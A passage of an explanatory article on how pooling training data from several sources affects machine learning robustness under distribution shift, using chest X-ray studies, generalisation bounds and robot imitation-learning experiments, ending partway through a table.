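# Diverse training sources and robustness to distribution shift, in pooled and federated learning

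## What do diverse sources, distribution shift and robustness mean?

A machine learning classifier learns from examples that come from particular sources, such as a hospital, a camera or a website. Its accuracy often falls on data from other sources. People commonly respond by gathering training data from more sources, hoping that a model that works at five hospitals will also work at a sixth. It sometimes does, depending on how the sources differ and what one measures.

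Chest X-rays are a convenient running example because several hospitals have released large collections of them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on radiographs from an Indiana hospital network. The model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images did worse on the Indiana images than on new images from NIH and Mount Sinai.

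More recent work shows that such drops can be large and erratic. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four public datasets and tested every model on the other three. They scored the models partly by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with a finding above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing). One network trained on PadChest, a Spanish dataset, reached 0.944 on new PadChest images, 0.814 on NIH images and 0.646 on images from Stanford. But a network trained on Stanford images scored higher on PadChest (0.880) than on Stanford images (0.816), while a smaller network of the same family fell to 0.590 on PadChest. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of this variation is probably chance. *CheXternal* (2021) even reports that six of eight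 models trained at Stanford did better than radiologists at detecting one finding, consolidation, in images from another institution.

### Sources, domains and pooled training

A source is a place or process that data come from, such as one hospital. A domain is the probability distribution of inputs $x$ (here, images) and labels $y$ (here, diagnoses) that a source produces. A hospital that replaces its scanners is still the same source but now produces a different domain. What counts as one source is partly a matter of convenience. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) count each public dataset as one hospital and one domain, but point out that a department with its own scanners could cause the same problems as a separate hospital. In *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, Piratla (2023) would define domains to suit the application,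 so patients of one age group could also form a domain.

The simplest way to use several sources is pooled training: merge everything and minimise the average loss. Researchers also call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. With $S$ sources, $n_s$ examples from source $s$, and $N$ examples in all, pooled training looks for the model $f$ that solves

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s}\ell\big(f(x_i^{s}),\,y_i^{s}\big) \;=\; \min_f \; \sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{n_s}{N}\,\hat R_s(f),$$

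where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\hat R_s(f)$ is the average loss on source $s$. The right-hand side shows that each hospital counts in proportion to its size. Pooling all 112,120 NIH radiographs with the 42,396 from Mount Sinai would give the two hospitals weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and a model could buy a small improvement at the NIH with a larger loss at Mount Sinai.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

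Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is used on. The joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$, and Piratla classifies shifts by which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. The new hospital has different images, but the probability of each label for a given image is unchanged. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as typical causes. In the pneumonia study, the average patient was 63 years old at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH.

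Covariate shift should in principle be harmless, because a model that had learned $P(y\mid x)$ correctly could apply it in any domain. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, agree for the case where only the patients differ, provided the training data cover the kinds of patient the model will be used on. But real models learn from finite data, and an image contains more than lungs. A cloudy patch in the lung is close to an invariant feature, one whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. A text marker in the corner of the film may correlate with pneumonia at one hospital but not elsewhere. This is a spurious correlation, a link between feature and label that holds in the training data but not in general. A model that relies on the marker can fail under covariate shift even though the relation between the lungs' appearance and pneumonia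 has not changed.

Under label shift, $P(y)$ changes but $P(x\mid y)$ does not. Pneumonia looks the same, but more or fewer patients have it. In the pneumonia study, 34.2% of Mount Sinai radiographs carried a pneumonia label, against 1.0% in Indiana. Suppose nothing else differed. An image with an 80% probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai has odds of 4 to 1. Dividing by Mount Sinai's prior odds (0.342/0.658, about 0.52) and multiplying by Indiana's (about 0.010) gives odds of 0.08, or a probability of roughly 7%. A model calibrated to Mount Sinai's base rate would therefore raise far too many alarms in Indiana, although it would still rank the patients in the right order. Castro and colleagues note that if the new hospital's prevalence is known, one can correct for the shift by reweighting the training examples.

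Concept shift is a change in $P(y\mid x)$, so that the same image would get a different label. For example, radiologists write phrases like "cannot exclude pneumonia", which are labelled differently in different datasets. Uncertain findings are a separate category in the Stanford dataset, according to Rafferty and Rajan, while in the NIH dataset they are often forced into yes or no. Adding images from a hospital with a different labelling rule will not settle which rule is right, and someone may have to relabel the images. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) attribute poor transfer between X-ray datasets to "a shift in the labels" rather than in the images. This sounds closer to concept shift than to label shift as defined here.

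Real hospitals usually differ in more than one way. In the pneumonia study, the patients' ages, the prevalence of pneumonia (by a factor of about thirty) and the labelling methods all differed. People labelled the Indiana images by hand from the reports, a proprietary text-processing system labelled the NIH images, and a model fitted to 405 hand-labelled reports labelled the Mount Sinai images.

### What a model may see, and when

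Suppose a team trains a model on data from the NIH and Mount Sinai and wants to use it in Indiana. Researchers distinguish settings by what data the team can get from Indiana.

| Setting | Data before use | Role of the new hospital's images during use |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | Labelled data from the training hospitals only | Cases to classify; the model stays fixed |
| Domain adaptation | The same, plus images from the new hospital, usually without labels | Cases to classify; the model stays fixed |
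| Test-time adaptation | Labelled data from the training hospitals only | Cases to classify, and unlabelled material for changing the model |

Domain generalisation is the strictest of these because it allows no data from the test domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) observes that a method therefore has to assume that something stays the same between the training domains and the new one. Methods differ in what they assume. It is also hard to guarantee that no such data has been used. Many studies start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that this leaks information whenever the supposedly unseen domain resembles ImageNet.

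Test-time adaptation changes a trained model while it is in use, using only unlabelled test data. The version in *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) works without the original training data, which a hospital would lack if it had bought the model without the patient records used to train it. It adjusts a small set of the model's parameters on each batch of new images so that the model's predictions become more confident. Some methods resemble both test-time adaptation and domain generalisation. The one in *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* (2025) alters each incoming image to match the brightness distribution of the training images and leaves the model unchanged. It uses the new hospital's images one at a time, but the paper classes it as domain generalisation, which seems fair because the model learns nothing from them.

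### Three meanings of diversity

People who call a training set diverse may mean simply that it has many sources, such as ten hospitals rather than two. The number of sources is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how varied the data are if all ten hospitals belong to one chain with the same scanners and the same kind of patient.

They may instead mean that the sources' distributions differ greatly. A rough test is whether a classifier can identify which dataset an image came from using the image alone. Rafferty and Rajan's classifier did so almost perfectly for their four chest X-ray datasets. By this standard the four are very diverse, but the test does not show whether the differences are related to disease. A classifier could recognize a hospital's images just from its habit of stamping an "L" on the left side of the film.

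In the remaining sense, sources are diverse if the relation between a misleading feature and the label varies among them. Breathing tubes, for example, are visible on X-rays of very sick patients. Suppose that at hospitals A and B, 60% of patients with a visible tube have pneumonia. Pooling A and B leaves the tube as good a predictor as before, however different the two hospitals' images look. At hospital C, most tubes belong to patients recovering from surgery, and only 10% of patients with a visible tube have pneumonia. If C is added to the pool, a model that relies on the tube makes mistakes on C's patients, which pushes training towards using the lungs instead. C would add this kind of diversity even if it used the same scanner as A.

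Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, call features like the tube at A and B "spurious invariant features", which keep the same distribution across the training sources but change outside them. Comparing A with B would not reveal such a feature. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make a related distinction among the seven image datasets in their benchmark. In six of them, the domain changes how the pictures look and probably gives no information about the right label. In the seventh, Colored MNIST, a set of artificially tinted handwritten digits, the domain changes the relation between image and label.

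Variation among sources can also cause harm. Pneumonia was nearly thirty times as common at Mount Sinai as at the NIH, so any mark that identifies the hospital also predicts pneumonia in the pooled data, though it may not predict pneumonia within either hospital. Compton and colleagues attribute much of the harm from adding hospitals' data to such correlations between hospital and disease.

### Why the number of examples must stay fixed

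Adding a source normally adds examples, and more examples tend to help wherever they come from. Adding Mount Sinai's images to the NIH's would enlarge the training set by 38% and increase the number of pneumonia cases nearly twelvefold, from 1,353 to 15,868. If the new model then did better in Indiana, the improvement could be due to the second hospital, the extra images or the extra pneumonia cases, and we could not tell which from the result alone.

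The remedy is to compare training sets of equal size, such as 20,000 images from one hospital against 10,000 from each of two. Compton and colleagues did this by cutting their two-hospital training sets down to the size of the one-hospital sets, and the second hospital then looked less useful. Zech and colleagues went further in one experiment by drawing five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only the rates at the two hospitals, from 5% at each to 9.9% at one and 0.1% at the other. This design isolates the link between hospital and diagnosis because the number of sources and examples stays fixed.

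If the total number of images is fixed, each source contributes fewer as sources are added, and a model may end up with too few images from any one hospital to learn much about it. If the number per source is fixed instead, the total grows with the number of sources. The number of sources is also hard to separate from how much they differ, since ten hospitals chosen at random will usually span a wider range than two. An experimenter who wants to vary one without the other has to choose the hospitals deliberately.

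Federated learning trains one model across many data holders, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends model updates, rather than the data, to a coordinator that combines them. The same 20,000 radiographs could be held by two clients or two hundred, so how data is split among clients is separate from both the amount of data and the number of sources.

### Measuring robustness

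The simplest measure is average accuracy on an unseen domain, such as the share of correct answers at a hospital that supplied no training data. Benchmarks usually hold out each domain in turn, train on the rest and average the results. A buyer may care more about the hospital where the model will run than about the average hospital. Similarly, some theorists bound the expected error over a hypothetical population of domains, while others, including Wang, Bai and colleagues, bound the error on any domain in a given set.

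Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy across predefined groups. Compton and colleagues treat each combination of hospital and diagnosis as a group, which gives four groups for two hospitals and one disease. Worst-group accuracy is then high only if the model does well on both sick and healthy patients at each hospital.

Effective robustness starts from an empirical regularity. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that a model's accuracy on ordinary test data predicts its accuracy under shift quite reliably, especially for models without any special training for robustness. If $\beta$ is the trend line fitted to such ordinary models, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

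$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big),$$

its accuracy under shift beyond what its accuracy without shift would predict.

These measures can give conflicting results. In this invented example, two models are tested on 1,000 patients at a new hospital, 100 of whom have pneumonia. The groups are the patients with pneumonia and those without it.

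| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the training hospitals | 94% | 86% |
| New hospital: 900 patients without pneumonia | 95% | 86% |
| New hospital: 100 patients with pneumonia | 40% | 76% |
| Average accuracy at the new hospital | **89.5%** | 85.0% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 40% | **76%** |
| Accuracy that the trend line predicts | 91% | 81% |
| Effective robustness | −1.5 points | **+4.0 points** |

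Model 1 gives more correct answers but misses 60 of the 100 sick patients. A rule that always answered "no pneumonia" would have an average accuracy of 90%, higher than either model, but a worst-group accuracy of zero. Model 2 also has higher effective robustness, because it loses less accuracy under the shift than a model with its modest ordinary accuracy normally would. This doesn't prove that Model 2 is the better choice, since a mediocre model can have high effective robustness.

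Effective robustness needs care when comparing models trained on different data, as research on diverse sources usually does. Data from Mount Sinai are ordinary test data for a model trained there but shifted data for a model trained only at the NIH. If NIH images are the only ordinary test set, the Mount Sinai model can look unusually robust merely because its training data came from elsewhere. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and Balashankar, 2023) proposes predicting shifted accuracy from several ordinary test sets at once, which together cover the training distributions of all the models. This method reduced the apparent advantage of some models trained on captioned web images.

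## Why should more sources help, and how many are needed?

Training a model on several hospitals for use at a new one involves two levels of sampling, first of hospitals from a population of hospitals and then of patients from each hospital. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) describes a case with the same structure at a smaller scale, a diagnostic system trained on several scans from each patient, where each patient is a domain and each scan an example. Standard learning theory has only one level of sampling, so it would treat 10,000 radiographs from five hospitals as 10,000 independent observations. But those radiographs provide little more evidence about how a model will perform at a sixth hospital than five independent observations would.

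### Two levels of sampling

Take a model that somebody has already trained, and estimate its error rate over the whole population of hospitals by testing it at $E$ of them on $n$ patients each. Write the loss on patient $i$ at hospital $e$ as

$$L_{ei} = \mu + b_e + w_{ei}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the population average, $b_e$ is the amount by which hospital $e$ is harder or easier than average, and $w_{ei}$ is the remaining variation from patient to patient. Let $b_e$ have variance $\sigma_b^2$ and $w_{ei}$ have variance $\sigma_w^2$, both with mean zero. The estimate is the average of all the losses:

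$$\hat R=\mu+\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}b_e+\frac{1}{En}\sum_{e,i}w_{ei}.$$

All patients at a hospital share the same $b_e$, so testing more of them does nothing to average it out. If the hospitals are independent draws, and so are the patients within each, the variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{E}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{En}.$$

Suppose the standard deviation of the loss is 0.10 between hospitals and 0.5 within them (0.5 is the maximum for a loss of 0 or 1).

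| Hospitals × patients | Between-hospital variance / $E$ | Within-hospital variance / $(En)$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 2,000 | 0.002 | 0.000025 | 0.045 |
| 5 × 200,000 | 0.002 | 0.00000025 | 0.045 |
| 50 × 200 | 0.0002 | 0.000025 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 × 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000025 | 0.005 |

Sampling a hundred times more patients at the same five hospitals leaves the standard error unchanged, while spreading the original 10,000 patients over fifty hospitals cuts it by two thirds. An analyst who treated all 10,000 patients as independent would report a standard error of 0.005, nine times too small for the five-hospital design.

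The formula always gives a lower variance when a fixed number of patients is spread over more hospitals, but each hospital costs money to enrol. If enrolling a hospital costs $c_h$ and labelling a radiograph costs $c_r$, the cheapest way to reach a given variance is to take $n=(\sigma_w/\sigma_b)\sqrt{c_h/c_r}$ radiographs from each hospital. With the numbers above, and if enrolling a hospital costs as much as labelling 1,000 radiographs, $n$ is about 158.

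The calculation assumes that the hospitals are independent. If they belong to one chain and any two have error rates with a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for 50 hospitals of 200 patients rises from 0.015 to 0.072, which is larger than the standard error for five independent hospitals. The calculation also estimates only the population average, $\mu$, and the next hospital's error rate will usually differ from it. Even a team that knew $\mu$ exactly should expect a difference of about 0.10. Testing at more hospitals does not reduce that spread, though a better model might.

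The formula also assumes that the model was chosen before anyone looked at these hospitals. Training compares many candidate models on the same hospitals and keeps the one that performs best, which favours models that happen to do well on the hospitals sampled. With a standard error of 0.045, a model with a true error rate of 22% can easily look better than one with 20%. A guarantee for a trained model therefore has to hold for all the candidates at once, and most of the theory below is about how many sources or examples this requires.

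### A bound for one known target

An older and widely used result has no population of hospitals. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider one source domain $S$ and one target domain $T$, and bound the target error $\varepsilon_T(h)$ of any classifier $h$ in a class $\mathcal H$ (for instance, all linear classifiers on ten features):

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)+\lambda .$$

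The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the part that training reduces.

The distance $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ compares the two domains' inputs, without labels. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images. The distance is twice the largest gap between those two fractions over all pairs of classifiers. Differences between hospitals that no classifier in the class can detect therefore do not affect the distance.

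The last term, $\lambda = \varepsilon_S(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h^*)$, is the smallest combined error on both domains that any classifier in the class can achieve, and $h^*$ is the classifier that achieves it. If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in the class does well on both domains, so we cannot expect training on the source to produce a good one for the target.

The proof starts from the fact that, on target images, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. So $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their disagreement rate on target images. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on source images plus half the distance. On source images, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

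A team can estimate the distance from unlabelled images, which adds a further term of $4\sqrt{(2v\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta))/m}$, where $m$ is the number of images from each domain and $\delta$ is the probability of an unlucky sample. The VC dimension $v$ is the largest number of points that the classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. It is 3 for straight lines in a plane and 11 for linear classifiers on ten features. With ten features and $\delta=0.05$, the extra term is about 0.60 at 10,000 images per domain and 0.07 at a million. Estimating $\lambda$ is harder because it requires labels from the target.

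The bound shows how adding a source can help and hurt at once. Suppose 80% of hospital A's patients are middle-aged and 20% are elderly, while the new hospital has 60% and 40%. Hospital B has 40% and 60%, so pooling equal numbers from A and B reproduces the new hospital's age mix exactly. At every hospital, 20% of radiographs are doubtful, whatever the patient's age. A and the new hospital label doubtful images negative, but B labels them positive. Assume that the hospitals agree on the labels of all other images, and let the class contain every rule based on the patient's age group and the kind of image.

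| | A alone | A and B pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible training error | 0 | 0.06 |
| Half the distance to the new hospital | 0.20 | 0 |
| Error of the best shared classifier, $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.10 |
| Bound on error at the new hospital | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Actual error at the new hospital | 0 | 0.08 |

Adding B removes the distance but raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.10, because the best shared classifier calls every doubtful image negative and so contradicts B's labels on a tenth of the pool. The model itself does something worse. Three quarters of the pool's doubtful images of elderly patients come from B, so the rule with the lowest training error calls those images positive, and that is wrong for 8% of patients at the new hospital. The bound went down while the actual error went up, which can happen because a bound only limits how bad things can get. (If 30% of images were doubtful,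 the bound would rise too, to 0.24.)

Comparing bounds is a poor way to choose sources, because in realistic cases the bound is often too loose to constrain anything. If the class of diagnostic models can express a rule that separates hospitals as sharply as Rafferty and Rajan's dataset classifier did, half the distance is close to its maximum of 1 and the bound permits any error rate. Yet several of Rafferty and Rajan's models transferred quite well. Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024) give a similar caution in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, citing experiments by Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) in which the theory was of little use for predicting generalisation. The distinction between the bound's terms still matters, because unlabelled images can show that a new source looks like the target but not that the two agree about labels.

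### How many domains suffice?

The Ben-David bound compares two given domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, instead study how many domains a learner must sample from the population before its classifier works on nearly all the rest.

Dwork and colleagues set an acceptable error rate $\tau$, say 0.3, and define a classifier's domain error as the share of domains in the population where its error exceeds $\tau$. The domain sample complexity is the smallest number of sampled domains with which some algorithm can keep this share below a chosen $\gamma$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the distribution over the population. This is stricter than requiring a low average error because, as they point out, a classifier with an average error of 0.25 could be perfect in three quarters of domains and wrong about everything in the rest.

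They make one substantive assumption, that some classifier in the class has error at most $\tau-\alpha$ in every domain, for some positive margin $\alpha$. The domains need not be related in any other way. The assumption is mild when $\tau$ is 0.3 but strong when it is 0.01. Hospitals that label doubtful images differently, like A and B above, can still share a classifier that is wrong on 10% of images at each, but not one that is wrong on only 1%.

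The number of sources needed depends on the domain shattering dimension, which is the size of the largest set of domains that the class of classifiers shatters. For example, with $\tau=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.1$, a classifier succeeds at a hospital if its error there is below 0.2 and fails if its error is above 0.3. The class shatters two hospitals if it contains a classifier that succeeds at both, one that fails at both, one that succeeds only at the first, and one that succeeds only at the second. Shattering $k$ hospitals requires a classifier for each of the $2^k$ patterns of success and failure.

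A class of classifiers shatters a set of hospitals if, for every subset, it contains a classifier that succeeds at exactly those hospitals and fails at the rest. Success at some hospitals in the set then gives no information about the others. If the class cannot shatter any large set, a classifier that succeeds at many sampled hospitals has few ways to fail at others. This is the reasoning behind the VC dimension, applied to whole hospitals instead of single images.

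The algorithm itself is simple. For every candidate classifier, estimate the error at each sampled hospital and take the worst. Then choose the candidate whose worst error is lowest:

$$\hat h=\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\;\max_{e=1,\dots,E}\;\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_e(h).$$

Because an acceptable classifier exists, the chosen one must also be acceptable at every sampled hospital, up to estimation error. With $k$ for the domain shattering dimension, the share of the population where it fails is then at most of order

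$$\frac{k\log^2 E+\log(1/\delta)}{E}.$$

With a dimension of 5 and 50 hospitals, the classifier would fail at about a tenth of hospitals, ignoring constants and logarithms, which may be large. To prove this, Dwork and colleagues treat each hospital as a single data point, at which a classifier passes (error below $\tau-\alpha$), fails (error above $\tau$) or does neither. They then show that, with high probability, no classifier passes at every sampled hospital while failing at a large share of the hospital population.

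Pooled training has no such guarantee. Suppose it must choose between two classifiers. The first has an error of 0.3 in every domain. The second has no errors in half of the domains and an error of 0.5 in the other half, for an average of 0.25. Pooled training picks the second because its average error is lower, even though its error is unacceptable in half of the domains, and collecting more domains would only make that choice more likely. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the aim. A company that ships one model to a thousand hospitals and cares about the total number of mistakes should prefer the second classifier.

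The dimension also gives a lower limit on the number of domains a learner needs, which Dwork and colleagues prove is roughly proportional to $k$. Their proof may require adding a few domains to the family, and the limit applies to a slightly stricter error threshold. The proof uses a population in which almost every domain is uninformative because all classifiers are perfect there, so a learner has to sample many domains to find the few informative ones.

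They also show that, for a class of VC dimension $v$, the domain shattering dimension is at most a constant times $v\log(1/\alpha)$, and that it is this large for some classes and families of domains. Any class that can be learned within a single domain can therefore be learned across domains, given enough of them. This is less reassuring for modern networks, because a network with millions of weights typically has a VC dimension in the millions or more, which exceeds the number of hospitals that exist.

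What makes smaller numbers plausible is similarity among domains. If every hospital in the population closely resembles one of ten reference hospitals, in the sense that each reasonably good classifier has nearly the same error at both, then the dimension is at most ten, however complex the model. If all hospitals are that similar to one another, one is enough. So the number that matters is closer to the number of distinct kinds of hospital than to the number of hospitals. Unfortunately the dimension is generally hard to compute, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledge, and a team cannot look up how many hospitals it needs. (Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features with the same best classifier in every source, has source-count results of its own.)

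Tsibulsky and colleagues study predictors that may answer with a set of labels, such as "pneumonia or oedema". They count a domain as a failure if the set leaves out the true label too often for any one disease. They show that with no margin and no restriction on the domains, linear predictors on two or more features can shatter any number of domains, so no finite sample of domains guarantees that performance on the sample reflects performance in the population. But their construction relies on differences between success and failure that roughly halve with every domain added. A margin $\alpha$ rules out such small differences, which fits the $\log(1/\alpha)$ in Dwork and colleagues' result.

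Structure in the domains can also limit how many sources are needed. Tsibulsky and colleagues assume that the features of each disease follow a normal distribution in every domain, with a covariance that differs between domains only in scale. Linear predictors on $p$ features with $|\mathcal Y|$ possible labels then need on the order of $|\mathcal Y|^2(p+\log(|\mathcal Y|/\delta))/\gamma^2$ sources to keep the failing share below $\gamma$.

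### How many examples from each source?

The min-max algorithm needs a good estimate of every classifier's error at every sampled hospital. Estimating them all to within $\epsilon$ of the true error takes on the order of $(v+\log(E/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ examples per hospital. Tsibulsky and colleagues' requirement has a similar form, except that it applies to each label separately, so a hospital with thousands of patients but only a handful of pneumonia cases would not qualify. In both results, the number of examples needed per hospital rises slightly as hospitals are added, because more estimates mean more chances for one to be badly off.

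Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, reaches the opposite conclusion for pooled training: the more sources there are, the fewer examples each must supply, down to a floor. The difference comes mostly from the goal. Zheng bounds an average over sources, in which one source's noise can offset another's. The criterion for the number of examples per source is

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\chi}{2\epsilon^2E}+\frac{\kappa v}{\epsilon c}.$$

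Here $\epsilon$ is how much the pooled classifier's training loss may exceed, on average, the loss of each source's own best classifier. The constant $\chi$ depends on the size of the loss and the confidence required, $c$ is larger when fewer cases have nearly even odds, and $\kappa$ is a logarithmic factor that Zheng treats as constant. With Zheng's illustrative values and $\epsilon=0.1$, the criterion becomes about $921/E+50$.

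| Sources | Examples per source under the criterion | Examples per source at which Zheng's bound actually reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 234 | 463 |
| 50 | 68 | 115 |
| 500 | 52 | 66 |

The last column comes from solving the underlying bound exactly. Zheng simplifies the solution by dropping a positive term, so a dataset can meet the published criterion and still miss the target. For example, with 5 sources of 234 examples, the bound is about 0.15.

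The paper is an unreviewed preprint without experiments, but the stronger reasons for caution lie in how the criterion is derived. It treats an upper bound on the loss as a requirement, although such a bound shows only what is enough for success. Failing to meet the criterion therefore does not prove that learning must fail. The floor of 50 arises because the proof has each source train its own classifier on its own $n$ examples. Sources with something in common might need far fewer.

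The proof also seems to contain an error. It requires the pooled classifier's average training loss to be no higher than that of separate classifiers fitted to each source, but separately fitted classifiers always do at least as well on their own training data. In the example of hospitals A and B, each hospital has a perfect rule, but no pooled rule can get below 6% training error. Zheng's bound on that gap nevertheless shrinks to zero as the data grow. At best, the formula holds only where sources agree about labels. It is plausible that extra sources can replace some but not all of the examples from each, but this proof does not establish it.

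### New domains from outside the population

The variance formula and the shattering results both assume that the new hospital comes from the same population as the training hospitals. They guarantee nothing about a hospital from a different population, however many sources there were. For example, data from fifty adult hospitals may be enough to estimate a model's average error at adult hospitals to within 0.015, while its error at a children's hospital remains unknown.

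Dwork and colleagues want to carry medical research from well-funded flagship institutions to remote communities, but if only flagship institutions supply data, the guarantee covers only flagship institutions. To be covered, remote clinics would need a real chance of entering the sample, and hospitals usually enter a training set because they have digital archives and a legal department willing to share data. Federated learning raises the same question of who gets sampled through the participation gap, which is the difference in expected loss between clients that took part in training and clients that did not.

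The min-max classifier can fail at rare kinds of hospital even when they belong to the population from which the training hospitals were sampled. If 2% of hospitals use an unusual scanner, a random sample of fifty will miss all of them with probability $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. The classifier could then fail at every such hospital and still satisfy a guarantee that allows failure at 2% of hospitals.

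Information about the new hospital can partly make up for this. Unlabelled images would show how far its inputs are from the training data, which is the distance used in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, but $\lambda$ would remain unknown. Dwork and colleagues leave open whether a learner could need fewer training domains than their lower limit if it may adjust its classifier using unlabelled images from the test domain.

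### Spreading the training data evenly

Another response is to prepare for any test distribution that is varied enough, without assuming a population of sources. Loukas and colleagues measure variety by entropy, which is highest when the inputs are spread evenly over everything that could occur. They consider the worst error over all test distributions whose entropy is within some gap $g$ of that maximum. They prove that if a learner can reach the same average error whichever distribution it trains on, training on evenly spread inputs minimizes this worst-case error. Evenly spread data leave no region with few training examples. A model with 5% average error on uneven data may make all its mistakes in such a region, and a new hospital may have most of its patients there.

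For a model with error $r$ on evenly spread inputs, the worst-case error is at most $r+\sqrt{g/2}$. This bound is 0.15 when $r=0.05$ and $g=0.02$, and it grows quickly as the test distribution becomes more concentrated. Loukas and colleagues ran a test on artificial two-dimensional data, drawing 500 training points from a bell-shaped distribution and widening it step by step. The worst-case error fell as the points spread out.

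By this argument, a new source helps if it fills a gap in the inputs, and another hospital like those already in the pool could even make the data more lopsided. But the theorem assumes that every input has a single correct label, so it cannot account for hospitals like B. It also leaves out the built-in tendencies of particular models and errors from finite samples. Photographs and radiographs vary in so many ways that no real dataset comes close to covering the variations evenly. As a practical substitute, Loukas and colleagues gave more weight to training examples from sparse regions, but this worked only where they could estimate how sparse each region was.

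## What happens when sources are added in controlled experiments?

In theory, a new source should help when it covers inputs that the pool lacks and its labels are consistent with the pool's. To test this directly, researchers would train the same kind of model on few sources and on many, with the same total number of examples, and measure performance on a source left out of training. Few studies do all of this, because most researchers have to use existing datasets. Robotics is a partial exception, since researchers can choose how many rooms to record in.

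### More rooms or more demonstrations

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) used imitation learning, training a model to control robot arms by copying recorded human demonstrations. The model, called a policy, takes in camera images and outputs movements. People used a hand-held gripper with a camera to record two tasks, pouring from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on a mouse pad. Each room or other setting where people recorded counts as one environment, which corresponds to a source.

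For each task, the team recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, always with the same object, and about 3,400 were usable. They trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 environments, using all, half, a quarter or a smaller fraction of the demonstrations from each. They skipped combinations with fewer than about 100 demonstrations, which left 21 policies per task. Each policy made five attempts in each of eight new environments, and testers scored the attempts without knowing which policy was running.

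This grid allows comparisons between training sets of equal size, such as about 107 demonstrations in one environment and roughly three in each of 32. Scores in new environments rose with the number of training environments even when the total number of demonstrations stayed constant. Adding demonstrations in the same environments improved scores at first but soon made little difference. Policies trained on half of the demonstrations did about as well as those trained on all.

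New objects were easier to handle than new environments. In a parallel experiment with up to 32 objects in a single environment, training on eight objects was enough to score above 0.8 out of 1 on unseen objects, and training on 32 raised the score above 0.9. The total amount of training data grew with the number of objects.

The team then gave each environment its own object and varied both together. Performance stopped improving at about 400 demonstrations with 8 environment-object pairs, 800 with 16 pairs, and 1,600 with 32 pairs, or 50 per pair in each case. Someone with 8 pairs and 400 demonstrations would therefore need demonstrations from new pairs to improve the policy. The variance formula for testing a model at several hospitals is similar, in that adding patients at the same hospitals has diminishing returns.

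Adding variety within each environment helped less than adding environments. Recording up to four objects per environment helped when there were few environments, but made almost no difference with 16.

Finally, the team trained policies for four tasks with 32 pairs. Two of the tasks were new and had 50 demonstrations per pair. Average success rates across eight new environments ranged from 85% to 92.5%. These averages are fairly uncertain. For pouring, the success rate had a standard deviation of 19.4 percentage points across the eight environments, which implies a standard error of about 7 points. The team also fitted power laws to the results and predicted that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs to reach a score of 0.99, but each curve is fitted to only six data points and the prediction extrapolates far beyond them.

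### Scenes, skills, robots and demonstrators

In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied several ways in which robot data can vary besides environment. They used AgiBot World, a collection of over a million demonstrations recorded on one type of robot. They pretrained each policy on a tenth of the collection, chosen in one of three ways, then trained it further on the same demonstrations of four test tasks.

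| Pretraining sample | What it lacks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
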